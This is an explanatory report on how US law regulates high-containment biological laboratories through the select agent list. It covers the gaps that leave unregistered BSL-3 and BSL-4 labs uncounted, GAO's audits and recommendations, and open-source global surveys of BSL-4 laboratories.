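# High-Containment Laboratories Outside Licensing and Inspection, and the Comparison with AI Developers Below Regulatory Thresholds

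## What high-containment laboratories are and which of them US law reaches

A high-containment laboratory is one built and run to keep dangerous microbes from infecting its staff or escaping from the building. Scientists use them to diagnose infections, develop drugs and vaccines, and study how pathogens cause disease. In the United States, the term covers the top two of four biosafety levels. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) is for agents that can spread through the air and cause serious or lethal disease, and biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is for dangerous agents that usually have no vaccine or treatment. Federal agencies, state health departments, universities and companies own these laboratories.

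The federal government registers and inspects laboratories that hold a pathogen or toxin from a fixed list, but it does not regulate high-containment laboratories as a class. A high-containment laboratory that holds nothing on the list can operate without any federal authority having to know about it. Lawmakers face a related design problem with artificial intelligence, since several recent AI laws apply only to developers above a certain size.

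### Four levels of containment

The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish jointly. At BSL-1, workers handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. They work on an open bench in a room that needs little more than a sink. BSL-2 is for agents that cause human disease but mostly enter the body through a needle prick, the mouth or a splash in the eye. The room is still fairly ordinary, but staff limit access, post warning signs and take care with sharp instruments. They carry out any procedure that might splash or raise a mist in a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps the agent away from the worker's face.

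From BSL-3 upwards, the building is part of the protection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, described how the biosafety levels differ in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). At BSL-3, staff do all open work with the agent in a cabinet, decontaminate all waste and any laboratory clothing going to the laundry, and give a blood sample that doctors can later use as a baseline when checking for infection. Self-closing double doors separate the room from the corridor. Fans keep the pressure lower inside than outside, so air leaks in rather than out, and no exhaust air is recirculated.

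At BSL-4, workers must also change clothes on entering and shower on leaving. They either handle the agent through the gloves of a sealed cabinet or wear a full-body suit with its own air supply, under enough pressure that a tear blows air outwards. The laboratory needs a separate building or an isolated zone, with its own air supply, exhaust, vacuum and decontamination systems. The manual's sixth edition, from 2020, keeps these levels, as GAO's summary in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) confirms. A parallel set of levels applies to work with infected animals. One variant, BSL-3 Agriculture, is for cattle and other large animals. It uses the walls of the room as the primary barrier and has almost all the features of BSL-4.

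A biosafety level describes the containment for a task, so a room can change level from day to day. In GAO's example, CDC and NIH recommend BSL-2 practices for diagnostic work with the anthrax bacterium and BSL-3 practices for riskier work, such as experiments that expose animals to it through the air. The institution and the scientist in charge choose the level after weighing the risks of the organism and the experiment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Some owners build a laboratory to BSL-3 standards for future work but run it at BSL-2 for a time. "A BSL-3 laboratory" may therefore refer to how the laboratory is built or to the practices used in it, though strictly speaking a high-containment laboratory needs both the construction and the practices.

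That makes the level an awkward thing to hang a law on. Congress hung the law on the microbe instead.

### From shipping to possession

The Federal Select Agent Program began as a rule about shipping. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health secretary to list biological agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. The listed agents and toxins became known as select agents. CDC, which until then had regulated only the import of disease agents, issued rules that took effect in April 1997. A laboratory had to register before it sent or received a select agent, but it did not have to register if it only kept cultures it already had.

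In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores mailed to news organisations and two senators made twenty-two people ill, five of whom died. Congress responded first with the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime for certain people, including some with criminal records, to transport or receive select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended the program from transfer to possession and use. It also gave the Department of Agriculture parallel powers over threats to animals and plants, introduced background checks, created a national database of who holds which agents, and required Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services to review their lists every two years. CDC runs the health side of the program, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) the agricultural side.

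In drawing up the list, the health secretary has to consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. CDC and NIH weigh much the same things when they recommend a biosafety level. But Congress wanted a list because it feared theft and attack, while the biosafety levels grew out of researchers' efforts to avoid infecting themselves. A microbe can be a serious hazard to lab workers and their families without being much use as a weapon.

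### What a holder of a listed agent has to do

The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, contains the current rules under the title *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). The health department's own list has 36 entries, from Ebola virus and plague to ricin, and another eight fall under both departments. An asterisk marks the Tier 1 agents, which need extra security and include anthrax. A university that wants to work with anthrax would go through roughly these steps.

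A university applying to work with anthrax first appoints a Responsible Official, who must have the authority to make the site comply and be physically present there. For anthrax, the application can go to either CDC or APHIS, because both agencies' departments regulate it. The FBI then searches criminal, immigration and national security databases for the university, its Responsible Official, anyone who owns or controls the institution, and everyone who will have access to the bacterium. A public university is exempt from the check on the institution, but its Responsible Official is still checked.

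The university also writes three plans, for security, biosafety and incident response. It submits them with the application, reviews them every year, and tests them in a drill at least once a year. Since anthrax is in Tier 1, the security plan must provide at least three barriers between an intruder and the agent. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay the intruder until they do. The university must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and continue to assess them afterwards.

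CDC and APHIS may inspect the premises before they issue a certificate, and in 2009 GAO reported that they did so for every new applicant as a matter of policy. The certificate covers specific agents and activities at one location. It lasts three years at most, and the university needs approval before it adds an agent or changes what it does with one. An individual's access approval also lasts three years at most, down from five in 2009. Once the work is under way, federal inspectors can arrive unannounced and copy any relevant record. The Responsible Official must also ensure that every registered space has a separate internal inspection each year.

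If a vial goes missing, the university must tell CDC or APHIS and the police immediately, even if somebody later finds it. It must also immediately report any release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers. In either case, it must file a written form within seven days. The government can suspend or revoke the certificate, and all use of the agent must then stop. The health department's Inspector General can impose civil fines, which in 2009 were up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registering it is a crime. By April 2009, CDC had referred 48 organisations to the Inspector General, who had fined 13 of them just under $2 million in total.

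In ordinary regulatory usage, a notification informs an authority that something exists, a registration puts the holder on the authority's list, and a licence is permission the holder needs before starting. A select agent certificate is officially a "registration", but it is effectively a licence, because the government can refuse it and, with a few exemptions, nobody may possess a listed agent without one. The same rules also provide for notification. A hospital laboratory that finds plague in a patient's sample needs no certificate if it reports the find immediately, secures the sample, and transfers or destroys it within seven days.

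### The trigger is the microbe

Possessing a listed agent triggers these duties, regardless of the laboratory's containment level. A research group that keeps anthrax cultures needs a certificate even if it handles them at BSL-2, but a company with a new BSL-3 suite and no listed agents does not need one.

Whether the law covers a laboratory can therefore depend on small differences between microbes. The list in the eCFR includes the Far Eastern and Siberian subtypes of tick-borne encephalitis virus but not the Central European one. It includes the SARS virus and hybrids that add SARS virulence factors to the COVID-19 virus, but not the COVID-19 virus itself. The rules cover toxins only above a set amount per investigator, which is one milligram for botulinum neurotoxin. They exclude killed agents if the laboratory has tested its method of killing them, but they cover genetic material that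 can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

The list is also slow to change. For about a decade after SARS broke out in 2002 and 2003, a laboratory could keep the virus with no select agent duties. CDC proposed listing the virus in July 2009. Holders had until December 2012 to tell CDC that they had it, and those new to the program had until April 2013 to comply in full.

### What reaches everyone else

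The Congressional Research Service points out that no other federal law both covers laboratory biosafety in general and carries enforceable penalties. Federal policy and guidance mostly do not cover privately funded research. That leaves a manual, a set of grant conditions and general workplace law.

Laboratories across the country treat the manual that defines the biosafety levels as the standard text, but it is advisory and, according to GAO, "not a regulatory requirement". It becomes binding only through other requirements. Some agencies make adherence a condition of their grants, and CDC and APHIS have included parts of it in their inspection checklists. A company with no federal grant and no listed agent can choose whether to follow it.

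The NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules are more binding, because NIH makes them a term and condition of its awards (*Draft Policy Table of Changes*, 2026). An institution that receives any NIH funding for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material has to follow them for all such research, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. It must set up an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews each project the Guidelines cover and periodically reviews it again. An institution that breaks the rules risks losing its funding, which is a serious threat to a large university but not to a company that has never applied for a grant. GAO found in 2009 that many companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily.

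NIH has published the rosters of all the active committees on its register since June 2025, according to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Institutions must also post the minutes of these committees' meetings, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). But the rosters don't list laboratory rooms or pathogens. The Guidelines also cover only work involving genetic manipulation, so a group that grows a dangerous, unmodified microbe falls outside them, whoever funds the work. NIH has proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. Comments on the draft closed in October 2026, but the Guidelines remain in force until NIH adopts the new policy.

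Workplace law is the broadest of the three and the least specific. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect private employers, including high-containment laboratories, and it oversees the safety of federal employees. It has no authority over state and local government employees, which excludes most public universities and state health laboratories, though some states run their own inspectorates that cover them. It also has no authority over contractor employees at contractor-run Department of Energy sites. OSHA's role is to protect workers, and employers do not have to tell it that they have a BSL-3 room.

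### Four laboratories

US law clearly covers the university that works with anthrax. CDC and APHIS have its name, address and list of agents in the national database, the FBI has run background checks on its people, and inspectors can visit on any day.

The next case is a private firm that studies an unlisted BSL-3 agent with its own money. West Nile virus used to be the standard example, and GAO used it in 2009, but it no longer fits. CDC and NIH moved the virus down to BSL-2 for ordinary work in the 2020 edition of their biosafety manual, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* by the biosafety association ABSA, and NIH updated its own Guidelines to match in 2024. The Central European subtype of tick-borne encephalitis virus can replace it as the example, because the 2020 edition now recommends BSL-3 for that subtype, according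 to a Michigan State University summary.

A firm that grows this virus in a BSL-3 suite has no obligations under the select agent program and does not need a biosafety committee. If it imported the virus, there may be a record of the shipment under import rules, but no federal authority has to know that the laboratory exists. OSHA's inspectors are the only federal inspectors with a general right to enter. If the firm switched to the Siberian subtype, it would need a certificate from the select agent program before receiving it.

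A blind spot here means activity that is as hazardous as what the government regulates but that no authority has to count or inspect. Whether work with this virus qualifies is debatable, since the Central European subtype generally causes milder disease than the Far Eastern one, and the health secretary may have had good reason to list only the latter. But the gap includes other agents. GAO's 2009 report has an appendix of agents for which the manual recommended BSL-3 but which were not select agents, and SARS was off the list for a decade, which is hard to explain by mildness.

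If a university group with an NIH grant alters the genes of the same Central European virus, the university's biosafety committee has to review the project. NIH knows that the committee exists, and a neighbour may find the project by searching the committee's published minutes. The university's own committee also checks the work. NIH can withhold money, and OSHA can visit if the university is private. If the group only grows the natural virus, the Guidelines no longer apply, even though the work may be just as dangerous.

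A BSL-4 laboratory can fall outside registration if it holds no live select agents. CDC officials told GAO in 2009 that they believed they knew of every working BSL-4 laboratory in the country. They reasoned that nobody would bear the enormous cost of building one except to work with select agents that require it, and anyone holding those agents must register. GAO gave as a counterexample a laboratory then under construction in Richmond, Virginia, for the state's Division of Consolidated Laboratory Services. Its staff could commission the suite with harmless substitutes and do all their diagnostic work with chemical reagents, gene probes and perhaps inactivated agents as controls. GAO concluded that no law would then require them to register. The rules still exclude inactivated agents, so the reasoning holds today.

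CDC knew about the Richmond building and told GAO that the laboratory, though built as a BSL-4, would operate as a BSL-3. But no one had been required to tell CDC about it, and the select agent rules would not have given CDC the right to inspect it. Federal OSHA could not have inspected it either, because the staff were state employees, so workplace inspection was left to Virginia's own inspectors. The NIH Guidelines would have applied only if the division took NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material.

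A suite that holds only stand-ins and killed controls poses little hazard, but it matters because it could take in live pathogens at short notice. If a live Ebola sample came in for diagnosis, the staff would have to report it as soon as they identified it and transfer or destroy it within seven days, unless they already had a certificate to keep it. They could keep a virus not yet on the list indefinitely. The lethal Lujo and Chapare viruses were not listed until 2012.

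## What government auditors found when they asked who counts the laboratories

The law leaves many high-containment laboratories unregistered, but officials might still know about them, because an agency can count laboratories without being legally required to. GAO investigated this in 2007, during a boom in laboratory construction. After the anthrax letters, Congress raised NIH's biodefence research funding from $53 million in 2001 to about $1.7 billion in 2005. GAO found that several agencies had paid for new laboratories from separate budgets, with each agency judging its own needs, and that nobody had assessed the needs of the country as a whole.

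### Twelve agencies

The results first appeared in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony that GAO's chief technologist, Keith Rhodes, gave to a House subcommittee that October. The auditors chose 12 departments and agencies that owned, used, funded or regulated such laboratories. These were the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, the Interior, Justice, Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, and the Environmental Protection Agency. They asked each whether it had a mission to track the number of high-containment laboratories in the country, whether it needed to know that number, and whether it knew it. All 12 said they had no such mission and did not know the number.

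Several agencies said they did need the information. The FBI, for example, needed it for forensic work. The auditors also sent their questions to the CIA and three other intelligence bodies. Some had the job of tracking high-containment laboratories abroad but did not know the foreign total either.

Intelligence officials told GAO that domestic laboratories mattered to them because, after another attack like the one in 2001, investigators would want to check every place where someone could have prepared the material, including laboratories with no listed agents. They said a determined scientist could easily take a small amount of a select agent from a registered laboratory and grow it in an unregistered one.

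The agencies may have known more than their answers suggested, since an agency that knew of nine laboratories in ten would still have had to say that it did not know the total. CDC and APHIS knew the registered laboratories. The State Department kept a list of some high-containment laboratories to meet American commitments under the Biological Weapons Convention, and NIH knew which university laboratories it had paid to build. Outside the federal government, the Association of Public Health Laboratories had counted 139 BSL-3 laboratories in the state public health system in 2003, up from 69 in 2001. But no agency was responsible for combining these lists, and a privately funded laboratory with no listed agents might not be on any of them. CDC officials acknowledged to GAO that they did not know how many unregistered BSL-3 laboratories there were.

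The finding about the 12 agencies still seems to rest on answers they gave in 2007, because GAO does not appear to have asked the same questions again. In 2009 it reprinted the table of answers, citing the 2007 survey as the source. For its 2013 report, GAO interviewed White House officials and read documents, and in 2016 it examined how eight departments managed their own laboratories.

How much that matters depends on which answer is meant. Evidence from outside the survey also supports the answer that no agency had a duty to count. In written comments on the 2009 report, the health department asked GAO to state prominently that no law or executive order required any federal agency to know the number of BSL-3 laboratories. Anyone can check whether that has changed, because a new duty would normally appear in a statute or an order. It is harder to check from outside whether the agencies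 still don't know the number, and one could have started a tally since. In 2013, GAO still wrote that no reliable source for the total existed.

### What counts as one laboratory

The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed warned that the total depended on which unit was counted. CDC had two facilities with BSL-4 space, one containing two separate BSL-4 laboratories and the other four, so it could correctly be counted as one organisation, two facilities or six laboratories. Working floor space would have been a more meaningful measure, but the auditors often could not get it. They also had to decide when a laboratory that was still being tested became operational.

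GAO's own BSL-4 totals changed for similar reasons. In 2007 it counted 15, including sites under construction and at least one still in planning, and called the figure a lower bound. In 2009 it counted seven in operation and expected 13 once the rest opened. The 2007 total included a small NIH laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, that was built as a BSL-4 but run at BSL-3+, an informal name for BSL-3 with added safeguards. GAO left that laboratory off its 2009 list but kept the state laboratory in Richmond, even though CDC expected it to run at BSL-3.

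BSL-4 laboratories are few, expensive and conspicuous. BSL-3 laboratories are far more numerous, and each may be only a single room on an ordinary corridor, so counts of them are likely to vary more.

### A survey of biosafety officers

In April and May 2007, GAO also invited 724 people to complete a web questionnaire. It had found their names in public sources and believed they knew about biosafety laboratories. Many such people are biosafety officers, who oversee safety at a university or company. Of the 724, 295 (41 per cent) replied. Some said their institution had a high-containment laboratory that had not registered because it did not work with select agents.

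GAO reported only that "a number of respondents" had high-containment laboratories without select agents. It pointed out that nobody had a complete list of laboratories to sample from, that its own list probably missed some, and that two people from the same institution might both have answered. It concluded that the data were good enough to show that such laboratories exist, and suggested there might be many.

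A few truthful replies are enough to prove the first conclusion, but the second is little more than a reasonable guess. The respondents were not a random sample, so their answers cannot show what proportion of laboratories are unregistered. The method was also likely to miss the laboratories that are hardest to find by other means, because a search of public sources turns up a university with a website and a named biosafety officer but probably not a small company that publishes nothing. The auditors did not inspect the laboratories that replied, so the survey does not show whether those laboratories were safe.

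### The registered laboratories

The only firm numbers come from the select agent program, for which CDC and APHIS keep separate registers. The table gives the number of laboratories on each register and CDC's resources for overseeing those on its own, using figures GAO published in 2009.

| Year | Organisations with BSL-3 laboratories (CDC) | BSL-3 laboratories (CDC) | CDC inspectors | CDC program budget ($ million) | BSL-3 laboratories (APHIS) |
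|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 150 | 415 | 25 | 14.2 | 290 |
| 2005 | 210 | 782 | 29 | 13.5 | 293 |
| 2006 | 237 | 1,086 | 31 | 13.0 | 299 |
| 2007 | 238 | 1,176 | 27 | 14.3 | 303 |
| 2008 | 242 | 1,362 | 28 | 12.1 | 281 |

The number of BSL-3 laboratories on CDC's register more than tripled in the four years to 2008. University laboratories went from 120 to 474 and federal ones from 130 to 395. Commercial laboratories also multiplied, but only to 73. Over the same period, CDC gained three inspectors and lost about 15 per cent of its budget, without adjusting for inflation. The budget also had to pay for CDC's permits for importing disease agents.

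Each inspector had about 17 laboratories to cover in 2004 and about 49 in 2008. These figures somewhat overstate the increase in workload, because inspectors visit organisations, and the number of organisations per inspector rose only from six to between eight and nine. A university with six laboratories takes more work to inspect than one with three, but does not require twice as many trips. GAO found no evaluation of how the changes had affected the quality of oversight. By April 2009 CDC had 30 inspectors and expected a budget of $13.6 million, so the pressure on inspectors had eased a little.

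Construction explains only some of the growth in the table. The number of laboratories on CDC's register almost doubled between 2004 and 2005, which is very fast for buildings that take years to plan and commission. Full registration had been compulsory only since November 2003, and each organisation could decide whether a suite of rooms was one laboratory or several, so some of the growth may have come from how organisations filled in their forms. An existing laboratory also joins the register when it takes in its first listed agent. In 2008, eight organisations with BSL-3 laboratories moved from the APHIS register to CDC's after a change in the agent list, which helps to explain why CDC's count rose that year while APHIS's fell.

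In 2013 GAO reported that the number of registered high-containment laboratories had risen from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010, and took this as a sign that the overall number was still growing. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) disputed that there had been an expansion. GAO replied that it had used the most credible partial count because no reliable total was available.

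But the figure of 1,362 in the 2009 report covered only the BSL-3 laboratories on CDC's register, and APHIS had another 281. If the 1,495 includes the APHIS laboratories, the registered total fell between 2008 and 2010. Even a consistent series would not have settled the argument, because the number of laboratories outside the program could have changed without affecting the registered count.

The most recent of CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* came out in September 2025 and covers 2024. At the end of that year, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, four more than a year earlier. CDC was the lead agency for 193 of them and APHIS for 37. The two agencies carried out 196 inspections during the year, and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reported in June that the agencies issued 164 final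 inspection reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them within the target of 30 working days.

The register is shorter than it used to be. In 2008, CDC alone had 242 registered organisations with BSL-3 laboratories, more than the two agencies now have in total across all biosafety levels. This does not mean the country has fewer high-containment laboratories. Three organisations withdrew from the program in 2024 because they no longer needed to hold listed agents, and any BSL-3 laboratories they had are no longer on the register, even if they are still in use.

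Removing an agent from the list can also shorten the register. In November 2008 the list still included the Central European subtype of tick-borne encephalitis virus, so a private firm growing that virus would have had to register.

### Asking for someone to do it

In 2009 GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single body to regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories. The body would determine how many laboratories the country needed to counter biological threats, where they should be and what they should do. It would also determine how much capacity already existed, what total risk the expansion carried and what kind of oversight made sense, and it would develop national standards for designing, building and running the laboratories. It is hard to see how the body could determine existing capacity without some kind of count, though the recommendation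 did not use the word "registry".

The National Security Council sent no comments on the draft. The Department of Agriculture agreed with the recommendation and promised to help choose the body. The health department said it would work with the National Security Advisor if an evaluation went ahead, and conceded that knowing where all the BSL-3 laboratories were could be useful. But it warned that a new reporting requirement might burden private laboratories and would need federal money. The auditors accepted this, though neither they nor the department estimated the cost.

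The health department also doubted that one body could plan the country's laboratories. It argued that a laboratory lasts 50 years or more while needs change from year to year, and that the agencies have different aims, timetables and budgets. A BSL-3 laboratory can also do BSL-2 work, but the reverse requires renovation. It therefore makes sense to build for the highest level one expects to need, and a spare BSL-3 suite is valuable when a disease like SARS appears.

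These are good reasons to be wary of a central planner deciding that the country has too many laboratories, but much weaker reasons to oppose counting them. If spare capacity is valuable in an emergency, someone has to know where it is. GAO made a similar point in reply, calling the number of laboratories "a key requirement" for judging whether capacity was adequate. It also changed its recommendation to clarify that the evaluation should be periodic.

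After the report came out, the National Security Staff, who worked for the Advisor, rejected the recommendation. A representative told GAO that it was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security" to spend resources that way. When the auditors asked what criteria had led to this conclusion, the staff did not explain and suggested they take further questions to OSTP.

OSTP was more willing to talk, and its officials met the auditors in October 2011 and September 2012. The officials had at first taken the recommendation to mean a new body that would do all the evaluating itself. The auditors explained that the body could also coordinate the work of others. The officials still considered a government-wide evaluation of all high-containment laboratories too broad and cumbersome, but they supported regular assessments of what biodefence research the country needed and whether it had the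 laboratories to do it.

In 2013 GAO reworded its recommendations and redirected them to OSTP. It asked the office to ensure that someone periodically assessed national needs in biodefence research, including whether suitable laboratories existed, and to examine whether national standards were needed. By then the auditors were also arguing that tight budgets made it more important to set priorities. OSTP agreed to the new wording.

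The new wording was much narrower. It no longer called for a single body, and it left out the total risk of the expansion and the type of oversight required. An office could carry it out in full by comparing the government's research plans with the laboratories the government already knew about. Nobody would need to find a company that tests tuberculosis drugs in its own BSL-3 suite, for example, because that work has little to do with biodefence research. OSTP's examples of what the administration had already done included a national strategy on biological threats and tighter security rules for select agents. GAO observed that all of the examples concerned the work done in high-containment laboratories and the agents used there, not the laboratories themselves.

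### Later audits and the position in December 2025

Safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 and 2015 drew attention to how the government ran them. In 2016 GAO reviewed eight departments, and 15 agencies within them, that owned and operated high-containment laboratories. Three of the departments and five of the agencies had no policies for managing dangerous agents in these laboratories. Most of the agencies inspected their laboratories regularly, but senior officials in five departments did not routinely see the results, and those in four did not routinely receive incident reports. GAO made 33 recommendations.

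The following year GAO audited the select agent program itself. It criticized the program for, among other things, not being fully independent of the laboratories it oversees, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture have high-containment laboratories of their own. Both audits dealt with laboratories that some federal authority already knew about, because it owned them (the 2016 audit) or had registered them (the 2017 audit). The audits are useful evidence of how well the government supervises those laboratories, but they do not help to count the others.

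In 2023, GAO repeated its original proposal in a review of how the health department oversees research that could make pandemic pathogens more dangerous. It said a single federal body should evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government and determine the total risk from research on dangerous pathogens. This time it expressly included privately funded research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that nobody had implemented the recommendation by December 2025, sixteen years after GAO first made it.

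This is unusual for GAO's work on biosafety. Over the past decade, GAO has made 58 recommendations to federal departments on the safety and security of pathogen research, and the departments had carried out all but nine by the same date.

Many of those recommendations were easier to carry out because they asked a department to improve its own laboratory rules. In a typical case, the Department of Agriculture responded to the 2016 audit by issuing a policy in 2020 that requires its laboratories to report incidents to senior officials within two working days. A secretary can order such a change by memo. A body that evaluated every high-containment laboratory would need information from universities and companies that are not required to report to the government, and the health department had said in 2009 that a reporting requirement would need new regulation and new money. This obstacle may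 have influenced the National Security Staff's refusal more than its brief statement shows, but that is speculation because the staff would not give its criteria.

The Department of Defense nearly closed this gap for its own laboratories. In 2016 GAO recommended that senior department officials routinely receive the results of inspections at military laboratories not registered for select agents. In August 2020 the department began to require that every such laboratory in active use be inspected at least twice a year. But the results go to the laboratory's commander or director, and in 2021 officials said they planned no further action. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. Incident reports from these laboratories go no higher than the Army, Navy or Air Force, because the department has no central office that oversees agents outside the select agent list.

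## Open-source surveys of BSL-4 laboratories around the world

There is still no comprehensive international registry of high-containment laboratories, as Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues noted in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026). However, researchers have compiled a fairly full list of BSL-4 laboratories from public information.

The best-known survey is Global BioLabs, an online map that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University launched in May 2021 with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their team tries to find every BSL-4 laboratory that is operating, under construction or planned, and scores the laws of each host country.

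### How the project finds laboratories

Several central lists of BSL-4 laboratories had been published before the launch, although Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity* reported at the time that there had been none. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had mapped the major BSL-4 sites with data from 2010 and 2011, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* includes a table of laboratories by country.

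Global BioLabs researchers first collect the names of laboratories from previous studies, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. They read each institution's website for details such as construction dates and research focus, and search the literature and the internet for more. Then they contact each laboratory to check its entry, and an international group of experts reviews the whole dataset.

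Countries define maximum containment differently, so the project uses the criteria in the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. For each laboratory, the researchers try to record when it opened, how large it is, who owns it, whether it works on human or animal disease, and whether staff wear pressurised suits or use sealed cabinets. In 2023 they had the floor area of only 46 of the 69 laboratories and the location of only 62.

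### From 59 laboratories to 69

Lentzos and Koblentz published the first count, 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries, in *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* (2021). George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) put the total at 67 in 26 countries, and by the start of 2023 it was 69 in 27 countries. All three totals include laboratories that had not yet been built. Of the 69, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned.

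The table gives the figures by continent. The last column covers BSL-3+ laboratories, which the project counted for the first time in its 2023 report.

| Continent | BSL-4, all stages, 2021 | BSL-4, all stages, 2023 | BSL-4 operating, 2023 | BSL-3+, all stages, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 25 | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| Asia | 13 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| North America | 14 | 15 | 12 | 19 |
| Oceania | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
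| Africa | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 59 | 69 | 51 | 57 |

Asia accounted for seven of the ten laboratories added in those two years, and more than half of its 20 laboratories had yet to open. Nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and India, which already had two, planned four more. The rise from 59 to 69 therefore probably reflects announcements more than new working laboratories, and some of the planned ones may never be built. Better searching could also explain part of the rise, since the later count may include laboratories that opened years ago but were missed earlier.

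The long-term growth is better established. In *Biosafety and Risky Research*, his 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, Koblentz said that three-quarters of all BSL-4 laboratories had started operating since 2000. He attributed the first wave of new laboratories to the anthrax letters and the SARS outbreak.

Press reports often mixed up the totals. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 with "only 25" about a decade earlier. If the 25 were working laboratories, the right comparison is with 51, which means the number doubled rather than nearly tripled. Even that is uncertain, because *Network for safe and secure labs* (2018), a short article in *Science*, had already put the number at more than 50, so the three figures are unlikely to all be counts of the same thing.

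Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) contains a different mistake, placing the 51 operating laboratories in 27 countries. Seven of those countries appear to have had no such laboratory operating at the time: Brazil, Côte d'Ivoire, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Spain. That leaves 20, the number Koblentz also gave to Congress.

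King's College London's own publicity, *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), was not much clearer. It reported that the number of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had "risen to more than 100", a figure that combines BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories. The project had not counted BSL-3+ laboratories before, so much of the rise came from widening the search.

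Global BioLabs does not seem to have published a new total since then, and Garbuglia and colleagues still used the figure of 69 in September 2026. The closest thing to an update came from GAO, which wrote in February 2026 that 19 countries and Taiwan had operating BSL-4 laboratories and that four countries were planning or building them. But GAO took this from the Global BioLabs map, so it is not an independent check. It also closely matches the 2023 data, which had the same total of 20, including 13 members of the G20 group of large economies. On this evidence, no new country started operating a BSL-4 laboratory in those three years, despite talk of a boom.

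### Owners, sizes and neighbours

Most BSL-4 laboratories are public-health institutions. Of the 66 whose owner the researchers could identify, 41 were government public-health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, ten belonged to universities and two were private. George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* quotes Koblentz rejecting the idea that they are mostly secret military sites.

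Many BSL-4 laboratories are small. Of the 46 with a known floor area, 22 were under 200 square metres, about the size of a singles tennis court, and nine were over 1,000. The largest in 2021 was the 3,000-square-metre laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though a US government laboratory under construction in Kansas was due to be larger.

About three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories are in urban areas (46 of the 62 with a known location, including planned ones). The project calls a site urban if more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles. That is an average of about 2,500 people per square mile, a density that many suburbs reach. Lentzos and Koblentz worry that a crowded neighbourhood would make an accidental release worse. That is plausible for a disease that spreads between people, but a laboratory's location does not indicate how likely a release is.

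### Laboratories between the two top levels

The 57 BSL-3+ laboratories are in 28 countries. BSL-3+ usually means that staff do work that would normally be done at BSL-3 but carries extra risk, such as handling larger volumes or creating more airborne particles. These laboratories might add exit showers, exhaust air filters, liquid waste treatment or tighter access controls. The pathogen they most commonly work with is highly pathogenic bird flu. Scientists have also used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to make potential pandemic pathogens more virulent or transmissible.

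No international guidance defines BSL-3+, so the King's College London project counted laboratories that describe themselves that way. Its count of 57 BSL-3+ laboratories is therefore less reliable than its count of 51 BSL-4 laboratories. A laboratory with one added filter can use the name, while another doing the same bird flu experiments with better equipment may call itself BSL-3 and be left out. The project also found little or no research on whether the extra precautions at BSL-3+ laboratories are adequate for the riskier work.

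The figures also contain small inconsistencies. According to the report's summary, the majority of BSL-3+ laboratories are in Europe, but its table lists only 21 of the 57 there. A footnote gives 19 operating BSL-3+ laboratories in the United States, but the table lists 18 for all of North America. These discrepancies matter little to the overall picture, but they are a reason not to draw conclusions from a difference of one or two laboratories.

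### Scoring national rules

In 2021 the project took its assessment of national rules from the Global Health Security Index, which is led by the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative. Only about a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories received high scores for biosafety and biosecurity. For 2023 the researchers made their own scorecard, and 21 of 27 countries scored high for biosafety. The two scorecards measure different things, so the increase is not evidence that many countries passed new laws.

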